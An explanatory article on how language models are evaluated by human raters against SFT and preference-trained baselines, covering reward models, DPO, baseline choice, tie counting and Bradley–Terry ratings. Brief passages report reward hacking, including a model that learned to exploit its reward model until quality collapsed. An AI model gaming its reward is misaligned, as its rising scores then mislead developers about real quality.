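# Human evaluation of language models against supervised fine-tuned and preference-trained baselines

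## The models being compared and the ways their answers are scored

Human evaluation of a language model means asking people to judge the model's answers. Researchers use it mainly to test new training methods. They train one model by the new method, choose another as a baseline, give both the same prompts (the questions or instructions a user would type), and ask raters which answers are better or what is wrong with each. The baseline is usually either a supervised fine-tuned model, which has learned to reproduce example answers, or a preference-trained model, which has learned from judgements of which answers are better. Developers normally build a preference-trained model from one that has already learned from examples, so the two kinds of baseline are also stages of one process.

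### From base model to preference-trained model

Developers start with a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes an "objective mismatch" in such models, because capturing the statistics of language is a different goal from serving a particular user. Often nobody can write the user's goal down as a formula. For example, someone who asks for a funny reply can recognise one but cannot supply a definition of humour to train on. Developers can instead train the model to imitate answers that people find good, without stating what makes them good. They can also estimate what people want as a numerical reward and optimise the model for it. They usually apply imitation first.

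Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied supervised fine-tuning and then preference training to OpenAI's base model GPT-3, and reported how much data each step used. The resulting model, InstructGPT, is long out of date, but its training stages are still the simplest introduction to the subject.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model to reproduce example answers. InstructGPT's SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the project's team of about 40 contractors, who also wrote the example answers. Training raises the probability of each token in the example answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

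A model that imitates example answers more closely does not always give better answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summaries of Reddit posts, points out that the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing one synonym over another. It also trains the model to imitate the poor examples in the data along with the good ones. InstructGPT's SFT models began to get worse at predicting unseen example answers after a single pass through the data, but Ouyang and colleagues trained them for sixteen passes because longer training still improved human preference ratings.

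Preference training needs different data, namely judgements of which answer to a prompt is better. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these judgements are collected mainly because it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the others shown, and sometimes every answer shown is wrong.

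In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these judgements first go into a reward model, a model trained to predict human judgements of an answer, whose output then serves as the score to maximise. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. The reward model learns from the pairs by minimising this loss:

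$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, and $D$ the collection of comparisons; $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over $D$. The reward model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, $r_\theta(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$, an assumption about human choice known as the Bradley–Terry model. If the two answers score the same, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Minimising the loss therefore trains the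 model to score preferred answers higher than the alternatives.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. Because the reward has no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues had to shift the scale by hand until the contractors' example answers averaged zero. A high reward predicts that raters will like an answer better than the alternatives, but it does not separately measure whether the answer is true.

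In the last stage the model practises on prompts without any human answers, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D',\;y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\,\right]$$

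where $D'$ is the set of practice prompts, $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the SFT model gave to the same answer. The logarithm measures drift. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the SFT model costs $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, in reward. Averaged over the model's answers, this term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and the number $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts.

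The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate. Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty stops the model from collapsing onto a single type of answer and keeps its answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on. With a small $\beta$, the model is freer to increase its reward, including through answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too high. The SFT model is both the starting point for RLHF and the reference from which the penalty measures distance, so comparing an RLHF model with its own SFT model shows the effect of the preference stage.

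Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the model that maximizes the RLHF objective determines the reward, up to a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The pairwise loss above can therefore use $\beta\log\big(\pi_\phi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)$ in place of $r_\theta(x,y)$. Training then widens the log-probability gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, relative to the SFT model.

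### Four ways to score an answer

A single study can collect several kinds of human judgement. InstructGPT's raters compared answers, scored each one from 1 to 7 for overall quality, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made something up or failed to follow the instruction. Stiennon and colleagues asked for separate scores on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Other scoring methods are attractive because human evaluation is slow and costs money, and much of it has to be repeated whenever the model changes.

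An automatic overlap metric compares the answer with a reference answer that a person wrote. ROUGE, the best-known family of such metrics for summaries, counts shared words and word sequences. It takes very little compute, but it is a rough proxy for quality. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised one set of summaries for ROUGE and another for their reward model, people judged the second set better.

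A learned score comes from another model, which may be a reward model of the kind described above or an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare answers. The two are now harder to distinguish because many recent reward models are themselves language models that compare two answers using written criteria. The American developer Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), used human labels to calibrate both a reward model for training and a separate judge for evaluation. The judge predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with a rival model, GLM-5.2, and it won 56.3% when human raters made the comparisons. Keeping the judge separate from the reward model matters because the model being trained can learn to exploit its reward model. This happened in Reflection's first attempt at this training, and quality on the separate evaluation peaked early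 and then collapsed. For the same reason, a rising reward during training is weak evidence that answers are improving.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right. It suits arithmetic, multiple choice and short facts, and scoring it requires no judgment about style, but it leaves out much of what people use language models for. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for in 2022, against about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of benchmark-style tasks, and had raters compare the resulting models' answers with those of an SFT baseline. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons against the baseline and the T0 model 26.8%, while InstructGPT won 73.4%. RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several public benchmarks,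 including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, even though raters liked its answers more. Mixing some of the original pretraining objective into the reinforcement learning reversed much of that drop.

### One question, three answers

An invented example shows why the form of the question put to human evaluators also matters. Suppose the prompt is "Who reached the South Pole first, and when?" and the reference answer is "Roald Amundsen's Norwegian party reached the South Pole first, in December 1911." Three models reply as follows.

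| Answer | False statements | Sentences that add nothing | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Roald Amundsen's Norwegian party reached the South Pole first, in January 1912." | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Great question! Many explorers dreamed of this prize. Roald Amundsen's Norwegian party reached the South Pole first, in December 1911. It remains one of the most celebrated journeys in the history of exploration." | 0 | 3 | 0 |
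| "Roald Amundsen's Norwegian party." | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table lists the faults of each answer, which are fairly definite, but which answer is better depends on how much padding a rater considers as bad as one missing date. Someone who wants to learn the history will probably choose the padded answer, while someone who only needed the name may prefer the incomplete one. A rater who does not know the date and does not look it up could easily pick the false answer, which is complete, brief and confident.

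Overall preferences and error counts also give different information when a model changes. If new training turns the false answer into the padded one, an overall preference will most likely record only that the new answer won. An error count will show that the model removed a false statement but added three useless sentences, which a developer needs to know to fix the padding. Someone still has to weigh one fault against the other to decide whether the change was worthwhile.

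Automatic methods score these answers differently. A count of shared words favours the false answer, which repeats ten of the reference's twelve words, over the incomplete one, which repeats four. A strict accuracy test that requires both the name and the date fails both answers, although only the false one would mislead anybody. A reward model combines all three faults into a single score, using whatever weights it learned from past raters.

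Those weights can change as a model improves. Reflection's annotators gave an overall preference and also rated answers on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage and focus. The attribute ratings were mostly correlated, and one underlying factor had a 0.95 correlation with overall preference, which suggests that a single question captures most of what raters think of an answer. Coverage mattered most when annotators judged early, weak versions of Beam, but focus became more important relative to coverage in later, stronger versions. Equal preference scores from different months may therefore reflect different kinds of improvement.

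### Post-training in 2026

SFT and preference training once made up nearly all of post-training, the training a model receives after pretraining. Now they are often two stages among several. Lambert traces this growth through published recipes. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs, then added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when its result passes a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. DeepSeek R1's recipe centred on this kind of reinforcement learning and used preference reward models near the end to polish the result. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a common addition in 2026, developers train several specialist models, then have a single student model write its own answers while the relevant specialist scores them token by token.

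The role of preference training differs across these systems. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist teachers for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and used RLHF mainly for the chat teacher. Reflection merged two specialists into Beam and used its human-calibrated reward model on only one of them. In the *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) recipe, RLHF is one of several objectives in a final, joint reinforcement-learning stage. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists four stages, none of them named after preferences. Preference data has also changed since InstructGPT, which used contractors' judgements. Lambert notes that most of the popular data sets for DPO and similar methods now contain a strong language model's judgements instead.

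Researchers have not settled how the training stages interact, and *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats their order, their length and when to switch between them as an open problem. The later stages can have large effects. On a test of how well a model avoids giving wrong answers when it does not know, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 4.8 after SFT, 46.3 after reinforcement learning across many kinds of task, and 78.7 after two rounds of distillation. Raters who compared the finished model with its SFT version would be judging the combined effect of all the stages after SFT, so their ratings would not show how much of the difference came from preference training.

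## Choosing the baseline

When raters prefer a new model in 70% of comparisons, that figure depends as much on the baseline as on the new model. A weak baseline makes any method look good, and if a strong one differs from the new model in many ways, it is hard to tell what caused a win. Researchers mostly choose among five kinds of baseline, and a win over each supports a different conclusion.

### What a win over each baseline establishes

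The most direct baseline is the model from which the new training started, usually an SFT model. If raters prefer the new model, the added training improved the answers in their judgment. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a small comparison of this kind for a model trained by reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks. Annotators compared its answers with the starting model's without knowing which model produced which. By majority vote, the trained model won 50.7% of comparisons and lost 8.7%. The annotators were not experts, and the paper presents the result as a diagnostic check rather than a definitive evaluation.

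If a model's opponent isn't the version from just before the training stage being tested, readers may credit the wrong stage for an improvement. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), several models derived from Qwen, a family of open models, all faced the original instruction-tuned Qwen. The model trained with SFT alone won 79.0% of the comparisons that had a winner, and the one trained with SFT and then DPO won 82.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came before DPO, though the 82.0% result alone could be mistaken for the effect of DPO. DPO applied directly to the original model won only 46.9%. The same reasoning applies whether people or programs judge the answers. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) separates the stages by comparing a baseline, an SFT-only version, and a version trained with SFT and then DPO.

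An RLHF model is trained on preference judgements in addition to everything its starting SFT model was trained on. Comparing the two doesn't show whether the money spent on those judgements would have done as much good if spent on more example answers. To test that, a developer needs an SFT baseline trained on more human-written answers, such as the SFT-Full model in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). If the RLHF model beats this baseline at equal or lower annotation cost, the developer has evidence for spending the next budget on preference judgements.

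Testing whether a new preference-training method beats existing ones requires a preference-trained baseline, because an SFT baseline can't show this. The cleanest choice is a standard RLHF or DPO model trained on the same raters' judgements, so that only the method differs. If the baseline is another company's finished model, the training prompts, rating instructions and raters differ too. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the people who evaluate a model may not be the people whose judgements trained its reward model. If the evaluating raters share the tastes of one model's training raters but not the other's, that model has an advantage unrelated to its training method.

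A prompted model receives instructions or worked examples before each request, with no further training. Ouyang and colleagues built such a baseline from GPT-3 by adding a few-shot prefix, a short text with examples that led the model to treat what followed as an instruction. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team kept the one with the highest reward-model score. Beating a prompted model shows that training achieved something the chosen prompt did not. The result is weaker evidence for training when little effort went into the prompt, and two hours is little compared with the effort of a training project.

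The remaining option is to compare the model with human reference answers, but people easily read too much into a win over them. Each reference is whatever one person wrote for a data set, including any mistakes. One of InstructGPT's example answers has jobless claims rising from 860,000 to 870,000, although the passage it draws on gives 866,000 as the starting figure. *Command A* (2025) reports that Cohere generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one its reward model scored highest. In human evaluation, model answers could match or beat the human-written references in many multilingual data sets. References of that quality are useful as a fixed point of comparison, but they don't show how good an answer can be.

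### Conditions to match or report

Even a suitable baseline can differ from the new model for reasons unrelated to the method being tested. Researchers cannot remove every such difference, but they can measure some and report the rest.

**Base model and size.** *SLiC-HF* (2023) introduced a method of preference training without reinforcement learning and compared it with the RLHF summariser that Stiennon and colleagues had built. The new model had about 770 million parameters and the older one 6 billion, with a different architecture. Raters therefore compared the two SFT models first. The smaller one won 56% to 44%, which was not statistically significant. After preference training, one version of the new model beat the RLHF model 66% to 34%, and another won by the same 56% to 44% as the SFT model. The 56% result is therefore not evidence that the new method trains better than RLHF. The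 66% result is stronger evidence, but the new summaries were slightly longer, and the win rates became similar once the researchers controlled for length.

**Tuning effort.** Using identical training settings for two methods is not necessarily fair. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) searched separately for the best SFT and DPO settings on the same validation data. The learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the model, was twenty times higher for SFT than for DPO. A shared rate could have severely weakened one of the methods. The preferred answers in the DPO pairs were also the SFT examples, so the data differed only in the added rejected answers. The paper also varied the number of passes through the data and confirmed that longer training alone did not explain the gains.

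**Number of training runs.** The same training recipe gives slightly different models when the random seed changes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tried equal numbers of settings for each data set, then trained its best configuration with five seeds and reported the best run. If results are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which gives it an advantage over a baseline trained once even if the two recipes are equally good. In this case the main baseline was a released Tülu 3 model, whose developers had also picked the best of several seeds. The paper re-ran that model's evaluation with current code and got slightly higher scores than the published ones, so copying the published scores would have understated the baseline.

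A training run produces many intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and evaluators must choose which one to test. Picking the SFT checkpoint that best predicts unseen example answers can weaken the baseline, since InstructGPT's SFT models kept improving in human ratings after their predictions had begun to get worse. The strongest SFT checkpoint is also not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that high SFT scores did not reliably predict later gains, partly because training on simpler or more uniform examples can inflate those scores. This evidence comes from benchmarks rather than human raters, but it suggests that a careful study may need two SFT baselines, the best one available and the one from which reinforcement learning started.

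**Decoding.** A language model produces probabilities, and a decoding procedure turns them into text. A common setting is the temperature, $T$, which changes the probability $p_i$ of each possible next token to

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the token probabilities are unchanged, and as $T$ approaches zero the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to about 0.88 and 0.12, so unlikely words appear less often. For the sample answers in their paper, Ouyang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for InstructGPT and 0.7 for GPT-3, because GPT-3 does badly at high temperatures. They note that this slightly disadvantages InstructGPT. Using one temperature for both models and giving each its best temperature are both defensible, but the first compares the models under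 the same sampling setting, while the second compares them at their best.

The gap between two models can vary widely with the prompts used to compare them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports that raters preferred the English RLHF model to its SFT counterpart by 62% to 5% on harmlessness prompts, but only by 44% to 30% on helpfulness prompts. An average over both sets would mostly reflect how many prompts of each kind the researchers had included. The wording of prompts also matters. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that Apple had native speakers write prompts in each supported language after raters complained that translated ones sounded unnatural.

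### InstructGPT, the founding design

Ouyang and colleagues used several of these baselines at once, and many later studies resemble theirs. They trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and measured how often raters preferred each one to a common baseline, the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. They chose this baseline because its performance was near the middle of the group. A baseline that nearly always won or lost would make differences among the other models hard to see.

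The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers split the data by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets, and took at most 200 prompts from each customer. But customers had written these prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

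The same team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, ranked outputs for the reward model and judged the finished models, so InstructGPT might have learned only what those people liked. To check, the researchers hired a second group that had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. In a related test, reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of raters whose judgements they had been trained on, and 69.6% accurate for raters left out of training.

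These checks make it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely memorised individual raters' tastes, but they cannot show that customers would agree with the raters. The held-out raters came from the same two hiring platforms as the training raters, and neither group had written the customers' prompts, so both had to guess what the customer wanted. Raters also put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

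#### Overall preferences

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prefix in 71 ± 4%. The prefix thus cut the odds in InstructGPT's favor from almost six to one to about two and a half to one. A suitable prompt could provide a good part of the apparent benefit of training.

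The researchers also compared InstructGPT directly with the models fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 collections. Those comparisons show how well win rates against the common SFT baseline predict head-to-head results. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that InstructGPT beats FLAN equal InstructGPT's odds against the baseline divided by FLAN's. InstructGPT's win rate of 73.4% against the baseline gives odds of 0.734/0.266, or 2.76, and FLAN's 29.8% gives 0.298/0.702, or 0.42. The predicted odds are therefore 6.5 to one, a win rate of 87%, but raters preferred InstructGPT to FLAN in 78 ± 4% of comparisons. For T0, which won 26.8% against the baseline, the prediction is 88% and the result was 79 ± 4%. Both predictions had the right winner but overestimated InstructGPT's win rate by about nine points.

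#### Error labels

According to the raters' answers to the eleven yes-or-no questions, InstructGPT attempted the right task more often than GPT-3. It also more often obeyed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and wrote something suitable for a customer assistant. Most of the other labels, including violent content and harmful advice, applied too rarely to show significant differences. In tasks such as summarisation, the paper reports that InstructGPT hallucinated, or added information absent from the source text, 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

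The SFT model did better than either. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives rates for all three, combined across model sizes. Its figure for InstructGPT is slightly lower than the paper's.

| Model | Answers with made-up information | Answers suitable for a customer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 81.1% |
| SFT | 7.8% | 88.0% |
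| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 90.2% |

InstructGPT made things up less than half as often as GPT-3, but more than twice as often as the SFT baseline. The reduction appeared with SFT, and RLHF reversed part of it, so someone who saw only the comparison with GPT-3 could wrongly conclude that preference training reduces hallucination. Raters still preferred InstructGPT's answers overall.

A low error rate can also come from saying little. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the researchers tried a prompt telling models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. An automatic scorer rated 85.2% of the largest SFT model's answers as true, but only 20.6% as both true and informative. InstructGPT's figures were 61.0% and 31.5%. These results are a reason to check whether a baseline that looks cautious is also useful, though they don't explain the hallucination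 rates, which come from other tasks.

#### Benchmark regressions

The drop in benchmark scores after RLHF varied widely from test to test. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. "RLHF alone" was trained without the original pretraining objective, and InstructGPT was trained with it.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF alone | InstructGPT |
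|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

F1 and BLEU measure overlap with reference answers, and higher scores are better. With RLHF alone, the SQuAD score fell by almost 18 points. Mixing in pretraining data recovered the full loss, but raters liked the two versions about equally. The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty on the smallest model, but even 100 times the default did not repair the losses.

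Here too, the baseline affects which training stage appears responsible for the decline. On DROP without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and the RLHF-alone model 13.1. Most of the decline was already present in the SFT model, but a comparison between only GPT-3 and InstructGPT would not have shown this.

#### What the design left unequal

The comparison between InstructGPT and its SFT baseline is close to a before-and-after test, but reinforcement learning started from a separate SFT model. The baseline had trained on the example answers for sixteen passes, while the starting model had trained for two, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The researchers chose the SFT checkpoint by its reward-model score and the RLHF checkpoints by human ratings, which gave the RLHF models a small advantage because the final comparison also used human ratings. At the largest model size,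 RLHF used about twelve times as much computing as SFT.

These differences probably matter little for a margin as wide as 73.4%. The researchers tried several SFT models as starting points, and the choice did not affect the final ratings much. But if a later method beats its baseline by only two or three points, differences of this kind could account for its whole advantage.

### Stage comparisons in recent technical reports

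Developers of commercial models still compare training stages by human rating, though usually in less detail than OpenAI did in 2022. Apple's developers report that RLHF beat SFT by a win/loss ratio of 16 to 9 in human evaluations of their multilingual models. RLHF therefore won 64% of the comparisons that had a winner, but the ratio doesn't show how common ties were. RLHF followed SFT in the same training process, and both stages used 80% English and 20% multilingual data. But the RLHF stage also rewarded correct answers to mathematics and science problems, which a program could check, so the ratio measures the effect of the whole stage rather than preferences alone.

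Cohere's developers used the same baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to evaluate Command A before and after "polishing", the last phase of its training. Human annotators compared the two models on an internal set of prompts, where a score of 50 means the models were rated equally.

| Kind of prompt | Before polishing | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 43.2 | 50.4 |
| Reasoning | 41.4 | 51.4 |
| Code | 30.0 | 46.8 |

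The largest gain was in code, where Command A still trailed GPT-4o. Annotators compared each checkpoint with GPT-4o, so the scores do not measure how often they would have preferred the polished model to the unpolished one, and the InstructGPT results show that this rate is hard to infer. Apple's design comes closer to measuring the effect of a training stage, while Cohere's is more useful to a customer choosing between two companies' models.

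## Overall preference and the win rate

Apple reported its human evaluation as a ratio of wins to losses, and Cohere reported a score on which 50 means that raters found two models equal. Both figures summarise overall preference, which is raters' judgement of which answer is better all things considered. To convert one figure into the other, a reader needs to know how often raters called a tie. Both figures also depend on which options the researchers gave the raters.

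### Judgement formats

| Format | What a rater can report | What a rater cannot report |
|---|---|---|
| Forced pairwise choice | Which of two answers is better | That the two are equal, or how far apart they are |
| Pairwise choice with ties | A preference, or none | Whether tied answers are both good or both bad |
| Pairwise choice with ties and "both fail" | A preference, a tie, or that neither answer is acceptable | How much better the preferred answer is |
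| Ranking of several answers | A complete order from best to worst | The distance between neighbours, or whether even the best is acceptable |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | How good each answer is | A preference between two answers with the same rating |

A forced choice requires raters to pick an answer even when they have no preference. If they pick at random, their choices pull the win rate towards 50%. If they rely on a superficial cue such as length, the win rate partly measures that cue. A tie option avoids this problem but groups two excellent answers with two useless ones, so some researchers add a "both fail" option.

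Some formats also record how strongly the rater prefers one response. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and "much better" at each end, and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so the rater must favor one response. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a simple choice before training a reward model on them.

Ranking yields many pairwise results for little extra reading, but it forces each rater to put the answers in a consistent order. Someone who would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in separate comparisons can't report that in a ranking. With ratings, one person's 5 may be another's 6, so averages are easiest to compare when the same people scored both models. Ratings do show how good raters think the answers are, which a win rate doesn't, since a model can win 70% of its comparisons with answers that raters score at 2 out of 7.

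### Counting ties

In one experiment that compared trained models error by error, raters preferred the new model in 30.5% of comparisons and the baseline in 24.5%, and called the remaining 45% ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the new model's win rate is 30.5 + 22.5 = 53%. If the researchers drop the ties, it is 30.5 / (30.5 + 24.5), or 55.5%. A developer could also truthfully report that the new model won only 30.5% of comparisons, or that it won or tied 75.5%.

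Writing $W$, $L$ and $T$ for the shares of wins, losses and ties shows how the first two rules are related:

$$W+\frac{T}{2}=\frac12+\frac{W-L}{2},\qquad \frac{W}{W+L}=\frac12+\frac{W-L}{2(W+L)}$$

Dropping ties instead of splitting them evenly divides the win rate's distance from 50% by the share of comparisons that had a winner. Here that share is 0.55, so a win rate 3 points above 50% becomes one about 5.5 points above. The difference grows with the share of ties. Apple's ratio of 16 wins to 9 losses gives 64% without ties, but if three quarters of all comparisons had been ties, splitting them would have given 53.5%.

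Splitting ties between the two models and dropping them are both valid. If a tie is worth half a win, splitting ties estimates how often a user would be better off with the new model. Dropping them estimates how often the new model is better when a rater can tell the difference. Readers can work out both figures only if a paper reports the shares of wins, ties and losses separately.

### From win rates to ratings

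The Bradley–Terry model, which turns reward-model scores into probabilities, can also give each language model a single rating. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$, with no ties, and let $O_{ij}=p_{ij}/(1-p_{ij})$ be the corresponding odds. The Bradley–Terry model follows from the single assumption that odds multiply, so that $O_{ik}=O_{ij}\,O_{jk}$ for any three models $i$, $j$ and $k$.

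Now pick any model $r$ as a reference point and define the strength of each model as its odds against $r$, so $s_i=O_{ir}$. The odds of $r$ against $j$ are $1/s_j$, and multiplying along the chain from $i$ to $r$ to $j$ gives $O_{ij}=s_i/s_j$. Therefore

$$p_{ij}=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}=\sigma(\beta_i-\beta_j),\qquad \beta_i=\ln s_i$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the reward-model loss. The Elo scale, familiar from chess, stretches the same quantity so that odds of ten to one equal 400 points:

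$$R_i-R_j=400\,\log_{10}\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$$

Dropping ties in the example gives odds of 30.5/24.5, or 1.245, and a gap of about 38 points. Splitting ties gives a win rate of 53%, odds of 1.128, and a gap of about 21 points, so dropping them nearly doubles the apparent lead. A gap of 100 points means a win rate of 64%, and 200 points means 76%. As with reward scores, only the gaps between ratings have meaning, so a rating of 1,200 cannot be used to judge a model's quality without knowing how the other models scored.

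When many models are compared, a program looks for the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for trusting those ratings: comparisons must be sampled without bias, every model must be linked to every other through some chain of comparisons, and preferences must be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C.

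Overall preferences can fail to be transitive even when every rater is consistent. For example, three equal groups of raters might rank three models A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, because each group cares most about a different quality. Two-thirds of raters would then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing, although one model in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. If A and C are never compared, the error is larger. A is rated 120 points above B, and B 120 above C, which implies that A would beat C 80% of the time, but A would actually lose to C 67% of the time.

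### When raters weigh faults differently

Overall preference between two models can change with the raters, even when the answers stay the same. Suppose model A never makes false statements but leaves out three relevant facts in each answer, while model B includes every fact but also makes one false statement. Which model is better depends on whether a rater considers one false statement worse than three omissions. If 60% of raters do, A wins 60% of comparisons. If only 40% of a different group do, B wins 60%.

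Changing raters' instructions can have the same effect as recruiting different raters. InstructGPT's raters were told to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, which would favour B, but truthfulness first in the final evaluation, which would favour A.

The 60% figure doesn't show whether the raters disagree firmly or are all close to indifferent. Six in ten might always choose A and four in ten always B, or every rater might slightly prefer A and choose it 60% of the time. In the first case, a company could offer its users two versions of the product, but in the second that would be pointless. Asking the same people to judge several comparable pairs would help distinguish the two cases.

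Two models can also have the same win rate when their answers differ from the baseline's in opposite ways. Suppose every baseline answer contains one false statement and omits one fact. Out of 100 prompts, Model X removes the false statement on 60 and omits one more fact on the other 40. Model Y supplies the missing fact on 60 and adds a second false statement on the other 40.

| Model | False statements per 100 answers | Missing facts per 100 answers | Win rate against baseline |
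|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 100 | – |
| X | 40 | 140 | 60% |
| Y | 140 | 40 | 60% |

Both models win 60% of comparisons. This rate doesn't depend on how heavily raters weigh falsehoods against omissions, because each answer differs from the baseline's in only one fault. A win rate measures how often an answer is better, regardless of how much better it is.

Because X and Y have the same win rate against the baseline, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that each would win half of their direct comparisons. But if X's and Y's improvements are distributed independently across prompts, raters who consider a false statement worse than a missing fact would prefer X in 76% of direct comparisons, and raters with the opposite view would prefer Y equally often. A direct comparison therefore shows a difference that the win rates against the baseline do not, though only counting errors identifies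 what the difference is.

### Two preference-trained models with similar win rates

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared two preference-trained models with the same SFT baseline and with each other. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works like RLHF, except that a language model, instead of people, makes the judgements that train the reward model. The Google researchers trained small models from the company's PaLM 2 family and used a larger one to make the AI judgements. Three raters ranked each set of answers without ties, and the researchers calculated win rates from the rankings.

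| Comparison | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 52% |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF were not statistically significant. The Bradley–Terry model works fairly well here. From the win rates against SFT, it predicts that RLAIF would beat RLHF in 48% of summary comparisons and 49% of dialogue comparisons, within about three points of what raters chose. Both methods also made summaries longer. When the researchers estimated the results for summaries of equal length, the win rates over SFT fell to 59% and 61% but remained close to each other.

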